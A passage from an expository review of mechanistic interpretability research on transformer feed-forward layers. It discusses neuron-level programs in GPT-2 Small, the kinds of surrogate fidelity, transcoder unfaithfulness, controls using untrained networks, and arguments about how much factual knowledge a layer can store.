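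Six neurons in six layers together make words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". When Shilov and colleagues removed these neurons, the median KL divergence was 4.99, and the model could continue "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial". When they kept only these six and four generally important neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, the median was 0.053. Keeping only the four gave 3.15, which is lower than when only the six were removed. The other neurons in these layers therefore make the prediction worse when the six are missing.

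The six neurons partly duplicate each other. Removing any one of them hardly changed the prediction, and the strongest neuron and one other together worked almost as well as all six. The rule "after 'an', prefer words that start with a vowel" describes the group's effect, but it doesn't include how much each neuron contributes, so it could not replace the neurons.

The groups, of up to 128 neurons each, passed the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of the new texts. For 3.3% of texts, a single group passed in twelve or more layers. Groups with shuffled members passed for about 3% of texts, so roughly a third of the 10.3% may be due to chance or to individual neurons that matter on their own. Many of the groups handle common phrases such as "each other".

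The other 90% of texts may also have such groups. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last position in each text, and their method assigns each neuron to just one group at a time. They also did not count a text if removing the layers that a group occupies had too little effect. But for most texts, nobody has yet found a small set of neurons that explains even one layer's contribution.

### A program for the last layer of GPT-2 Small

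Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tried to write out the whole last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small as a program. The layer has 3,072 neurons without gates, and Balogh gave names and roles to 27 of them. A simplified version of the program follows.

```
count how many of the 7 consensus neurons are on

if neuron 2123 is strongly on:
    5 core neurons (including 2123) favour common
        tokens such as "the", "in" and ","
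    10 differentiators lower wrong candidates
        and help complete split words
    5 specialists respond to paragraph
        and clause boundaries
else:
    if 5 or more consensus neurons are on:
        the layer tends to make the correct token less likely

for every token:
    about 3,040 other neurons adjust the output
```

Each consensus neuron responds to a feature of ordinary text. One is on after words like "and" or "but" in the middle of a clause, and another is on for dates, names and amounts of money. In Balogh's earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, neuron 2123 was on for 94.7% of the tokens where no consensus neuron was on, and for 0.5% of those where all seven were.

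The layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so Balogh's groups add up to it exactly, as would any other division of the neurons. Whether the program describes the layer well depends on its conditions and on how much of the layer's effect the named neurons explain.

The main condition, "if neuron 2123 is strongly on", does not control anything. Setting this neuron to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on made no measurable difference either. This is expected, because all neurons in a feed-forward layer receive the same input at the same time and none receives another's activation. Neuron 2123's activation can help predict which other neurons are on, but it cannot switch them on. Balogh acknowledges that the program describes patterns of activity and not causes.

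It is also unclear how often the condition holds. The earlier paper reports that neuron 2123 has an activation above 0.1 for 11.3% of tokens, while *Darkness Visible* reports 70.9% at the same threshold. *Darkness Visible* counts absolute values, so activations between −0.1 and GELU's minimum of −0.17 also count as on, which could explain some of the difference. But the papers still disagree at a threshold of 1.0, where negative values cannot matter. The earlier paper reports 6.2% and *Darkness Visible* reports 11.3%. Both used about 500,000 tokens from the same Wikipedia dataset. Because 11.3% appears in both papers at different thresholds, one of them may state the wrong threshold.

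Balogh used two controls to check that the pattern is not a coincidence. In 1,000 random selections of seven often-active neurons and one rarely active one, the consensus count never predicted the rarely active neuron's activity as strongly as it did for the original neurons. The pattern was also absent from a GPT-2 with random weights. But both controls are easy to pass. Balogh had chosen the original neurons for their unusual activity, so random selections were unlikely to match them. In the untrained model, Balogh again looked at neuron 2123, which has no special role there. A fairer control would be to search the untrained model for its own best set of neurons.

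### How much the program explains

Balogh set groups of neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity.

| Neurons removed | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5 core neurons | +0.2% |
| 10 differentiators | +1.3% |
| 5 specialists | −0.3% |
| All 20 | +2.1% |

The earlier paper found that removing the whole layer raises perplexity by 16.9%, so the 20 neurons account for only about 13% of the layer's benefit, measured by the rise in loss. Balogh did not report a similar test for the seven consensus neurons. Most of the benefit probably comes from the roughly 3,040 neurons that Balogh could not interpret individually. The section on whether a short description can exist covers whether those neurons store facts.

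The claim that the layer does harm when five or more consensus neurons are on is also misleading. On these tokens, which make up 89% of the total, the layer lowers the average probability of the correct token, but perplexity can improve even when that average falls. For example, changing the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 in one place and from 0.001 to 0.01 in another lowers the average but improves perplexity from 33 to 11. Balogh suggests that skipping the layer when all seven consensus neurons are on would improve predictions, but in Balogh's earlier paper, doing so raised perplexity on those tokens by 10.1%.

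*Darkness Visible* concludes that no other layer of GPT-2 Small has a comparable structure. The evidence is the overlap between pairs of neurons, which is the number of tokens on which both are on divided by the number on which at least one is. In the last layer, the highest overlap among the core neurons was 0.998, while an automatic search of the other layers found at most 0.384. But the same search found only 0.123 in the last layer, so it missed the structure Balogh already knew was there and could have missed similar structures elsewhere. The earlier paper reports weaker versions of the consensus pattern in several other layers, including layers 7, 8 and 10.

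There is no good evidence yet on whether larger models have such a program. Balogh tested neurons in GPT-2 Medium and Large with the same numbers as those in GPT-2 Small and found no clear pattern. But neurons with the same number in different models are unrelated, so finding any equivalent neurons would require a new search in each model.

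## When a description that fits well is still wrong

Balogh's program for the last layer of GPT-2 Small adds up to the layer's exact output, although its main condition controls nothing. Matching the output is therefore not enough to show that a description is right. A surrogate can match the layer's output (reconstruction fidelity), match the whole model's predictions (replacement fidelity) or respond to changed inputs as the layer does (mechanistic fidelity), and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

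### Three surrogates for one small layer

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs:

y = (10x₁, x₂)

In the data, x₁ and x₂ are independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and x₃ always equals x₂. Later layers use y₂, but not y₁, to predict whether the next token is A or B. The probability of A is σ(3y₂), which is 95% when y₂ is 1 and 5% when it is −1.

| Surrogate | R² | KL divergence | Effect of changing x₃ from 1 to −1 |
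|---|---|---|---|
| (10x₁, 0) | 0.99 | 0.50 | none, as in the layer |
| (0, x₂) | 0.01 | 0 | none, as in the layer |
| (10x₁, x₃) | 1 | 0 | A falls from 95% to 5% |

The surrogate (10x₁, 0) explains 99% of the variance, but later layers use only the 1% it misses, so with it in place the model gives both tokens a probability of 50% on every input. The surrogate (0, x₂) reproduces almost none of the output but leaves every prediction unchanged. The surrogate (10x₁, x₃) matches both the output and the predictions perfectly, and would do so on any amount of similar data. However, it uses x₃ instead of x₂, an error that only a test in which the two differ can reveal.

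### Small errors that ruin predictions

Trained layers show the same mismatch between output error and predictions. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) calculated the best linear map for every feed-forward layer of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and llama-160m, a small model with SwiGLU layers, then replaced each layer with its map.

| Layer replaced | R² of the linear map | Rise in perplexity |
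|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |

A map with an R² of 0.96 nearly tripled the perplexity of llama-160m from its original value of about 41. A map with a much worse fit raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 4%, from about 64. Adding a small quadratic term to the map for layer 0 of llama-160m raised R² by only 0.002 but cut the increase in perplexity from 76 to 43.

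R² can also be high because one direction has a very large variance and dominates the total, like y₁ in the example above. This happened in layer 2 of GPT-2, where the linear map had an R² of 0.996 for the whole output but a median R² of only 0.16 for single output entries.

In practice, some descriptions also predict well but reconstruct poorly, as did the corrected neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared with transcoders. Good predictions don't establish the mechanism either. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters and its transcoder replacement had the same most likely next token in 98.7% of cases. The paper concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain why a certain type of circuit was missing from this model. But the figure measures only how closely the replacement matches the model's output, and transcoders can produce the same token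 through a different computation.

### A toy model of mechanistic unfaithfulness

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how ordinary training can produce a surrogate with the wrong mechanism. The true layer takes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data with a sparsity penalty learns almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then replaced about 5% of the data with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

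p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

At the point p, this feature alone gives the correct output. Having one active feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, and the features for those three inputs shifted so that they were no longer active at p. But the true layer computes its output at p the same way it does for any other input.

The error appears when an input changes. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, so the feature's activation at p is 3 − 2 = 1. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs are (0.9, 1, 1). The feature's activation also falls to 0.9, and if no other feature is active, the transcoder's outputs are (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). For these three inputs and outputs, every entry of the transcoder's Jacobian is 1, while the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix.

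Olah's proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training objective:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

In this example the difference is 6, because each of the six wrong entries adds 1. Computing full Jacobians takes a lot of compute for a large layer, so one multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. In the toy model, the penalty removed the extra feature, but the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly distorted.

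One weakness of the penalty is that a transcoder can reduce it with features that have large weights and very negative biases, because such features have steep slopes but are rarely active. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a layer spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for that concept and nine small ones that a description can leave out.

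Olah describes the note as preliminary, but the extra feature arises from repeated data and a sparsity penalty, which are both common when researchers train transcoders on text. Software licences, for example, appear on the web in many identical copies. A language model may also have memorised such a text, and a transcoder feature for it would then be faithful. Comparing Jacobians could help to tell whether the model memorised the text or only the transcoder did. However, the Jacobians of transcoders for language models match those of the layers only partly, as described in the two previous sections. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that even the best possible transcoder would score only a little higher than the strongest neurons.

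Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps. Suppose one layer computes b from a, and the next computes c from b. A cross-layer transcoder can compute both b and c directly from a, because a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean network whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matches the network's behaviour but wrongly implies that changing b would not affect c.

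### Familiar data and new data

Inputs that always occur together in one kind of text may occur separately in another, so a surrogate that confuses them can fail on new data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) gave an early demonstration with transformers trained to balance brackets or complete code. It simplified the models' hidden states, for example by keeping only the strongest directions or sorting the states into clusters. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on new bracket structures, deeper nesting and other programming languages. Some did better than the original on new data, so anyone relying on them would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

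Later evidence on single feed-forward layers is mixed. Whipp repeated the linear fits on *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles. Layers that were nearly linear on Wikipedia text were nearly linear on these texts too, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 across the layers of each model. But Whipp fitted new maps for each text, so the result shows that a layer's degree of linearity is stable, not that a map fitted to one text works on another. The four matrices that Balogh fitted to Wikipedia text did about twice as much damage on fiction as on Wikipedia.

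*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) asks whether a surrogate that matches a network also captures what makes the network useful. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a small ReLU network had an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear model. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions, but only 0.67 against the actual costs.

No linear surrogate could capture the network's advantage, because no linear function can beat the best linear model on the data used for fitting. The entire advantage was in the 8% of variance that the surrogate missed. The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 suggests that the surrogate also copied some of the network's errors.

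Eshbaugh then trained a network on California house prices from middle-income areas and tested it on the richest areas. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in both, with an R² of about 0.65. It predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas but more accurately in the richest ones. These were small networks on tabular data, but with layers too, we can't tell from a surrogate's agreement with a network which of the two is more accurate on new data.

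### A layer rewritten in English

A fidelity score also needs to be compared with the result of deleting the layer, which in one case completely changed the conclusion. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace part of a language model with written explanations. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature.

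To run the rewritten layer, they gave Llama 3 8B a text and one feature's explanation at a time, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how active that feature should be on the last token. They rescaled the ratings to match the distribution of the feature's real activations, kept the 32 highest and passed them to the transcoder's output matrix. Testing 10,000 texts took about 327 million ratings.

Using the transcoder alone raised the model's loss to that of a version of Pythia trained on about a quarter of the data. Replacing all the features with explanations raised it to that of a version trained on 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero had about the same effect, so the explanations preserved almost none of the layer's benefit. Paulo and Belrose also describe this baseline as predicting that every feature is inactive, but that is slightly different, because the transcoder's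 linear path would still contribute to the output if every feature were inactive.

The main problem was false positives. Even if the ratings had correctly identified 99% of the inactive features, they would have wrongly marked more than 320 features as active on each token, ten times the number that should be active. The actual rate was about 80%, which gives roughly 6,500 false positives per token before rescaling. Rescaling removed many of these but also set many correct activations to zero. An explanation can do well on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples and still be much too vague to replace a feature that is active on one token in a thousand.

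### Linear maps and compression as controls

A surrogate's R² is best judged against the R² of a linear map for the same layer. Whipp's linear maps had R² values from 0.22 to 0.996 across the layers of GPT-2. A surrogate with an R² of 0.95 would be a great improvement in layer 8, where the linear map has 0.22, but no improvement in layer 1, where the linear map also has 0.95.

A poorly fitted linear map makes the surrogate look better than it is. When Whipp trained a linear map for layer 1 by gradient descent, its R² was only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, and it needed about 50,000 steps to converge. Gradient descent is slow here because the layer's inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Solving the least-squares problem directly, as Whipp and Balogh did, avoids the slow convergence.

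If a surrogate works on compressed inputs and outputs, one should also run the original layer with the same compression, as Tan and colleagues did for their equations in Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, compression does not strictly limit what a surrogate can achieve, because keeping more of a layer's output can do more harm. As they kept more output components, perplexity first fell and then rose.

### Untrained networks and random features

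Interpretability scores for a surrogate's features need a different control, because features can look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, feature explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. As a further control, they kept the trained model but replaced each token's vector with new random numbers at every occurrence, and the explanation scores fell almost to chance.

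The likely reason is that text already has a simple structure, which a random network partly preserves. Features from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, so the trained networks had learned something that the standard scores did not measure.

Other measures better distinguish trained models from untrained ones. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, the autoencoders for a trained Pythia-1B did much better on most tests than the autoencoders for an untrained copy. They were only slightly ahead on explanation scores, and those for the untrained copy did better on one test of targeted interventions. A classifier that used the whole residual stream to predict properties of a text was right 94% of the time with the trained model, but still 84%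 of the time with the untrained one.

One can also keep the trained network and randomise the surrogate. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose output vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder. For another type of autoencoder, the interpretability score was 0.88 with the constraint and 0.90 without it. However, a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a vector's squared length free to change, so these vectors were not really random. When the output vectors were fixed, the explained variance fell to 58%.

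Korznikov and colleagues also created data from 3,200 known directions. Four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most frequent ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. The researchers did not test transcoders, but *Sparse Transformer*, which uses layers with known output vectors, suggests that transcoders have a milder version of the problem. The transcoders' reconstruction error was 1%, but the average cosine similarity between their output vectors and the true ones was 0.709.

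### Several explanations that pass the same test

More than one explanation of the same network can score perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every part. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in different ways, for example as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a".

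The researchers found 85 sub-networks that solved the task perfectly on their own. On average, each sub-network's neurons had 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing a neuron had the same effect as changing a step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

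The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. XOR has only four input combinations and a yes-or-no answer, so the test rules out few explanations. A feed-forward layer has thousands of outputs and far more varied inputs, which should rule out many more. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid sub-networks in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1.

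Researchers disagree about whether an explanation needs to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that one can settle for an explanation that predicts and controls the network's behaviour, and that simplicity alone did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Better tests can resolve some ambiguities. For example, two matrices that both reproduce a layer's output at one input can predict opposite effects of a change to that input, and the Jacobian shows which is right. Other ambiguities remain because the explanations are mathematically equivalent. The formulas ab and ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)² are equal for all inputs, so no comparison of inputs and outputs, and no proof about them, can separate the two. This hardly matters for predicting the layer's output, but it matters for editing the layer, because different explanations can assign the same step to different neurons.

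### What a claim of fidelity should report

Whipp recommends reporting both R² and the change in perplexity. The other failures described above call for further measurements:

- R² on held-out text, for the whole output and for typical single entries, next to the R² of an exactly solved linear map.
- The rise in loss with the surrogate installed, next to the rise from deleting the layer, from using only its average output and from using the linear map.
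- The rise in loss from compression alone, if the surrogate uses compressed inputs or outputs.
- The surrogate's responses to changed inputs, through a comparison of Jacobians and through larger changes that separate inputs which normally occur together.
- All of these figures on a different kind of text, without fitting the surrogate again.
- For features with written explanations, the rate of false positives on ordinary text, and the same interpretability scores for an untrained network and for a surrogate with random features.
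- How far the description changes when one repeats the fit with a different random start or a different sample of text.

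## Whether a short description can exist

A description that did well on all of these measures might have to be long. One general argument says that it must, because of the facts that a language model knows:

1. Feed-forward layers store many facts, such as where people were born.
2. Arbitrary facts follow no rule from which one could derive them.
3. A faithful description of a layer has to include the facts that the layer stores.
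4. The description is therefore about as long as those facts.

Unlike the earlier failures, which concern particular methods, this argument would apply to every possible description. But each of its premises has exceptions, which weakens its conclusion.

### How much a layer can store

Researchers measure a model's capacity by training it on random data whose information content they know, then calculating how many bits it must have stored to predict the data as well as it does. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used biographies of invented people. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

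The 135 million weights of a layer in the style of Llama 2 7B can hold 271 million bits, or about 34 megabytes, at 2 bits per weight. There are about 6.4 × 10^24 symbolic expressions with 11 nodes and 4,096 variables, so specifying one takes 82 bits, not counting the digits of its constants. One such expression for each of the layer's 4,096 outputs would take 42 kilobytes in total, about 1/800 of the layer's capacity.

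Later estimates of capacity differ by a factor of almost five. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity with random strings, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random relations between entities. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a small set of extra weights added to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its estimate for those weights may be too low.

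| What the model memorised | Bits per parameter | Megabytes for 135 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.78 | 13 |
| Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 17 |
| Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 34 |
| Random sequences, in the added weights | 2.00 | 34 |
| Random relations, larger sets | 2.04 to 2.19 | 34 to 37 |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 61 |

These figures are upper limits, and nobody has measured how many arbitrary facts a layer of a real model contains. Ordinary text also teaches a model grammar and other general patterns, which take up weights. Morris and colleagues found that once the training text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less of it and generalises more. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each biography appeared 100 times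 in training.

The argument also allows for a description somewhat shorter than the weights. The weights take up 271 megabytes at 16 bits each, so a perfectly compressed description of 34 megabytes would be about an eighth of that size.

### Where the facts are

Two experiments support the premise that feed-forward layers store facts. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) disabled groups of neighbouring layers and compared the effect on factual words with the effect on function words such as "the". The difference was 9.9 for feed-forward layers and 7.1 for attention. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better (R² = 0.67) than the number active for each token (R² = 0.41). The two counts differ in their feed-forward parameters, so feed-forward networks probably store facts.

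A single fact may be spread over many layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It disrupted the model's processing of a fact's subject and then restored parts of the original computation. Restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 8 gave a recovery of 0.78, and also restoring the first attention layer raised it to 0.94. No single feed-forward layer contributed more than about 0.03, so a description of one layer would contain only a small part of what the model needs to recall the fact.

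Other parts of a transformer can store facts too. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without any feed-forward layers also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual recall in Qwen-based models depends mostly on early attention layers.

In the experiment by Basareh and colleagues, the feed-forward layer cannot have held most of the facts. Their largest set had 49,920 facts, each with one of 16,640 possible answers, or about 700,000 bits in total. The smallest model that learned them had only 4,617 weights in its attention and feed-forward layers. Even at 32 bits each, these weights could hold no more than 148,000 bits, so at least 79% of the information must have been in the token vectors. However, every entity had its own token, unlike in ordinary language models.

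Balogh tested the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 160 fill-in-the-blank prompts about capitals, physics, animals and other subjects. For each prompt, Balogh added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 neurons outside the routing program and checked where the sum ranked the correct token. The correct token was in the top ten for 18 prompts, and its median rank was about 1,900. For example, "second" ranked 1st after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd as the capital of France.

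This is good evidence that the layer does not produce these answers by itself, but it could still help choose between candidates. Suppose earlier layers leave "Paris" and "London" tied, far ahead of all other tokens. If the last layer adds 2 to the score of "Paris", 1 to "London" and 3 to thousands of irrelevant tokens, "Paris" wins, even though the layer's own output ranks it below thousands of others.

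For each of 20 facts, Balogh also removed the 20 neurons that a standard attribution method identified as most important. The correct answer became more likely for 17 of the facts, so the removed neurons were not storing those facts. Both tests cover only the last layer of one small model, and Balogh accepts earlier findings that middle layers promote correct answers.

### Facts without a rule

Suppose a table assigns each of 10,000 people one of 200 birth cities at random. There are 200^10,000 possible tables, so specifying one takes 10,000 · log₂(200) ≈ 76,439 bits, or about 9.6 kilobytes. In any language chosen in advance, fewer than one table in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables.

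In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team isolated five feed-forward layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that could reliably look up the sports of 1,500 athletes from the tokens of their names. It then tested several hypotheses about how the neurons do this. The neurons turned out to depend on others in earlier layers, which counted against the hypothesis that single neurons recognise a full name and directly promote the right sport.

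Another idea was that the early layers turn each name into an essentially random code, which later layers look up. Such codes would not help a classifier predict the sports of athletes it had not seen, but classifiers' predictions improved steadily through the layers that were supposed to produce the codes. The team gave up after six or seven person-months.

Google DeepMind argues that this failure was to be expected. A network that follows a general rule has meaningful intermediate results, such as the edges in a picture, which help with many inputs. Such results do not help with pure memorisation. One can always describe a neuron exactly by listing its activation for every athlete, for example 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the network's output is then a sum of such lists. But a reader learns nothing from this beyond the table of athletes and sports.

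These facts have a short description, despite the failure. Given the list of names, the sports take at most 1,500 · log₂(3) = 2,377 bits, or 297 bytes, while the five layers have about 262 million weights. The table of names and sports is a short description of what the layers do in this task, but the team was looking for a readable account of how the weights encode the table.

Many facts are also less arbitrary than the random table. Google DeepMind gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" usually works and a model has to memorise only exceptions such as "children". Basareh and colleagues found that narrower transformers could memorise the same number of facts if the facts had some structure, for example if "A is B's sibling" always implied "B is A's sibling".

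A rule often removes only part of the information. Li points out that one can guess that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025, but the exact year still takes about 9 bits. If better training could find hidden rules behind such facts, newer models should know more of them for their size. Li tested this on open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their scores rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.91), and release date made no detectable difference. However, Li chose questions whose answers one cannot work out, so the result does not show how much of a model's knowledge is of this kind.

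### Layers built to store facts

Some researchers build fact-storing layers directly, by calculating the weights instead of training them. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, give an example that one can check by hand. Each input has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and the layer should return a chosen number h(i, j). The layer is

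y = Σₚ ReLU(xₚ) · (Ax)ₚ

where A has zeros on its diagonal and −h(p, q) in row p and column q. Take three positions, with h(1, 2) = 7 and h(1, 3) = 4. The first row of A is then (0, −7, −4). For the input (1, −1, 0), only neuron 1 is on, and its up value is (−7) · (−1) = 7. The input (1, 0, −1) gives 4 in the same way.

Each fact in this layer is a single weight with its sign reversed, so a person can read the layer as a table. The layer is a closed-form expression with a clear meaning, but it is no shorter than the table.

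For more general inputs, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate projection at random and solve a system of linear equations to find the up projection. The procedure takes only a few lines to state, but it requires the whole table as input, and individual weights no longer correspond to single facts. With favourable output vectors, the number of weights grows at the lowest possible rate, in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Trained layers stored the same facts with about one-twentieth as many weights.

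The most efficient way of storing facts may also be harder to read than a simple sum. A single matrix can store associations as a sum of terms vᵢkᵢᵀ, one for each fact. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) calculates that a d × d matrix can store at most p associations, where p log p = d²/2. For d = 4,096, p is about 630,000. A matrix that reaches this limit stores the associations in a fundamentally different way from the sum.

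Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show that one can nevertheless rewrite any feed-forward layer exactly as a sum over examples:

FF(z) = (1/F) · Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z)

Here xᵢ is one of F example inputs, yᵢ is the layer's output for it, and K measures how similar the example is to the current input z. Each term can be named after a known example, but these names do not show what the layer has stored, because the formula works for any sufficiently varied set of examples, even ones the layer never saw in training.

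The formula is also longer than the layer. It requires at least as many examples as there are neurons. For 11,008 neurons with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the examples contain 90 million numbers, and calculating K also requires the gate and up projections, which contain another 90 million.

### Superposition and interference

A list of facts could still be an incomplete description of a layer, because the stored facts affect one another. A space with 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has many more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions.

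The simplest example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, one takes the inner product of the vector with the feature's direction and applies ReLU.

| Active features | Inner products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One active feature comes out correctly, two come out at half strength, and three cancel. A description of only what each feature does would predict only the first case correctly. To predict all three cases, it has to include the features' directions. For a layer with 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions, the input directions alone take 67 million numbers, half as many as the layer has weights.

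How much this matters depends on the kind of fidelity one wants. Garcia and colleagues calculated the interference for a layer of their own design with randomly spread inputs and outputs. The correct answer's score exceeds that of any wrong answer by at least

1 − C · √(F log F / (m·d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the number of input dimensions and C a constant. The 1 comes from the fact itself and the square root from interference by all the others. As long as the difference is positive, the layer gives the right answer, and a plain table of facts predicts that answer without mentioning interference.

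However, the table does not give the layer's exact output, and it may not predict what happens when the input changes slightly. Attention gives the layer imprecise inputs, and Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer could use the stored facts reliably only when the difference was well above zero. For a fact with a small difference, interference can determine whether the model recalls it or gives a wrong answer.

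### A short program beside a long table

One reply to the argument is that a layer could consist of a short program and a long table, and the program might be worth knowing even if nobody reads the table. Balogh describes the last layer of GPT-2 Small as a readable program of 27 neurons and an opaque database of about 3,040.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), the table is in the vectors that represent people, and the program is in the feed-forward layer. Each person's vector contains the answers to all the questions about that person, such as a birthplace and an occupation. The layer only selects the answer that fits the question, so one sentence can describe it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the length of the vectors and the width of the layer need to grow only logarithmically with the number of people. They also trained small transformers,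 froze the feed-forward layer and replaced the vectors with ones for new facts. The layer selected the new answers correctly without further training.

This moves the table to the token vectors without making it shorter. It is also simplest when each person has their own token. For a name such as "Michael Jordan", which takes several tokens, part of the model must first combine the tokens and look up the person, as the five layers in Pythia did. A model could therefore have some layers with a short description and others that are mostly a table.

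In other small models, the table is in the feed-forward layer and the program is elsewhere. Dugan and colleagues replaced the entire feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts. The model gave the new answers, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%.

Separating the two is harder when they share the same weights. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* proposes changing the weights in different directions and measuring the effect on the loss. The average loss rises noticeably when a change disrupts general skills, which matter for many texts, but hardly moves when it disrupts only memorised content, which matters for few. Goodfire uses this difference to suppress memorised content. But removing the table would not by itself make the remaining program short or readable.

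### Single tasks and readable entries

The argument also does not rule out a short description of one task. Ten numbers describe most of what a small transformer does in modular addition, and 297 bytes are enough for the athletes' sports. Such descriptions predict what a layer does with the inputs they cover, but a set of them that covered everything the layer does would be long.

A long description can still be useful if a person can read one entry at a time, as with an encyclopedia. At 7.6 bits per birth city, 271 million bits could store about 35 million facts. The sentence "Anya Forger was born in Princeton" has 33 characters, so writing out all the facts this way would take about 1.2 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the weights. A reader could still find and understand a single entry in seconds.

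This works only if each entry is reliable by itself. Because of interference, an entry may be correct for ordinary questions and still fail to predict the output when other features are active. Transcoders provide entries of this kind, but the entries together do not yet reproduce the layer's output without error.

### The dispute over complete reverse engineering

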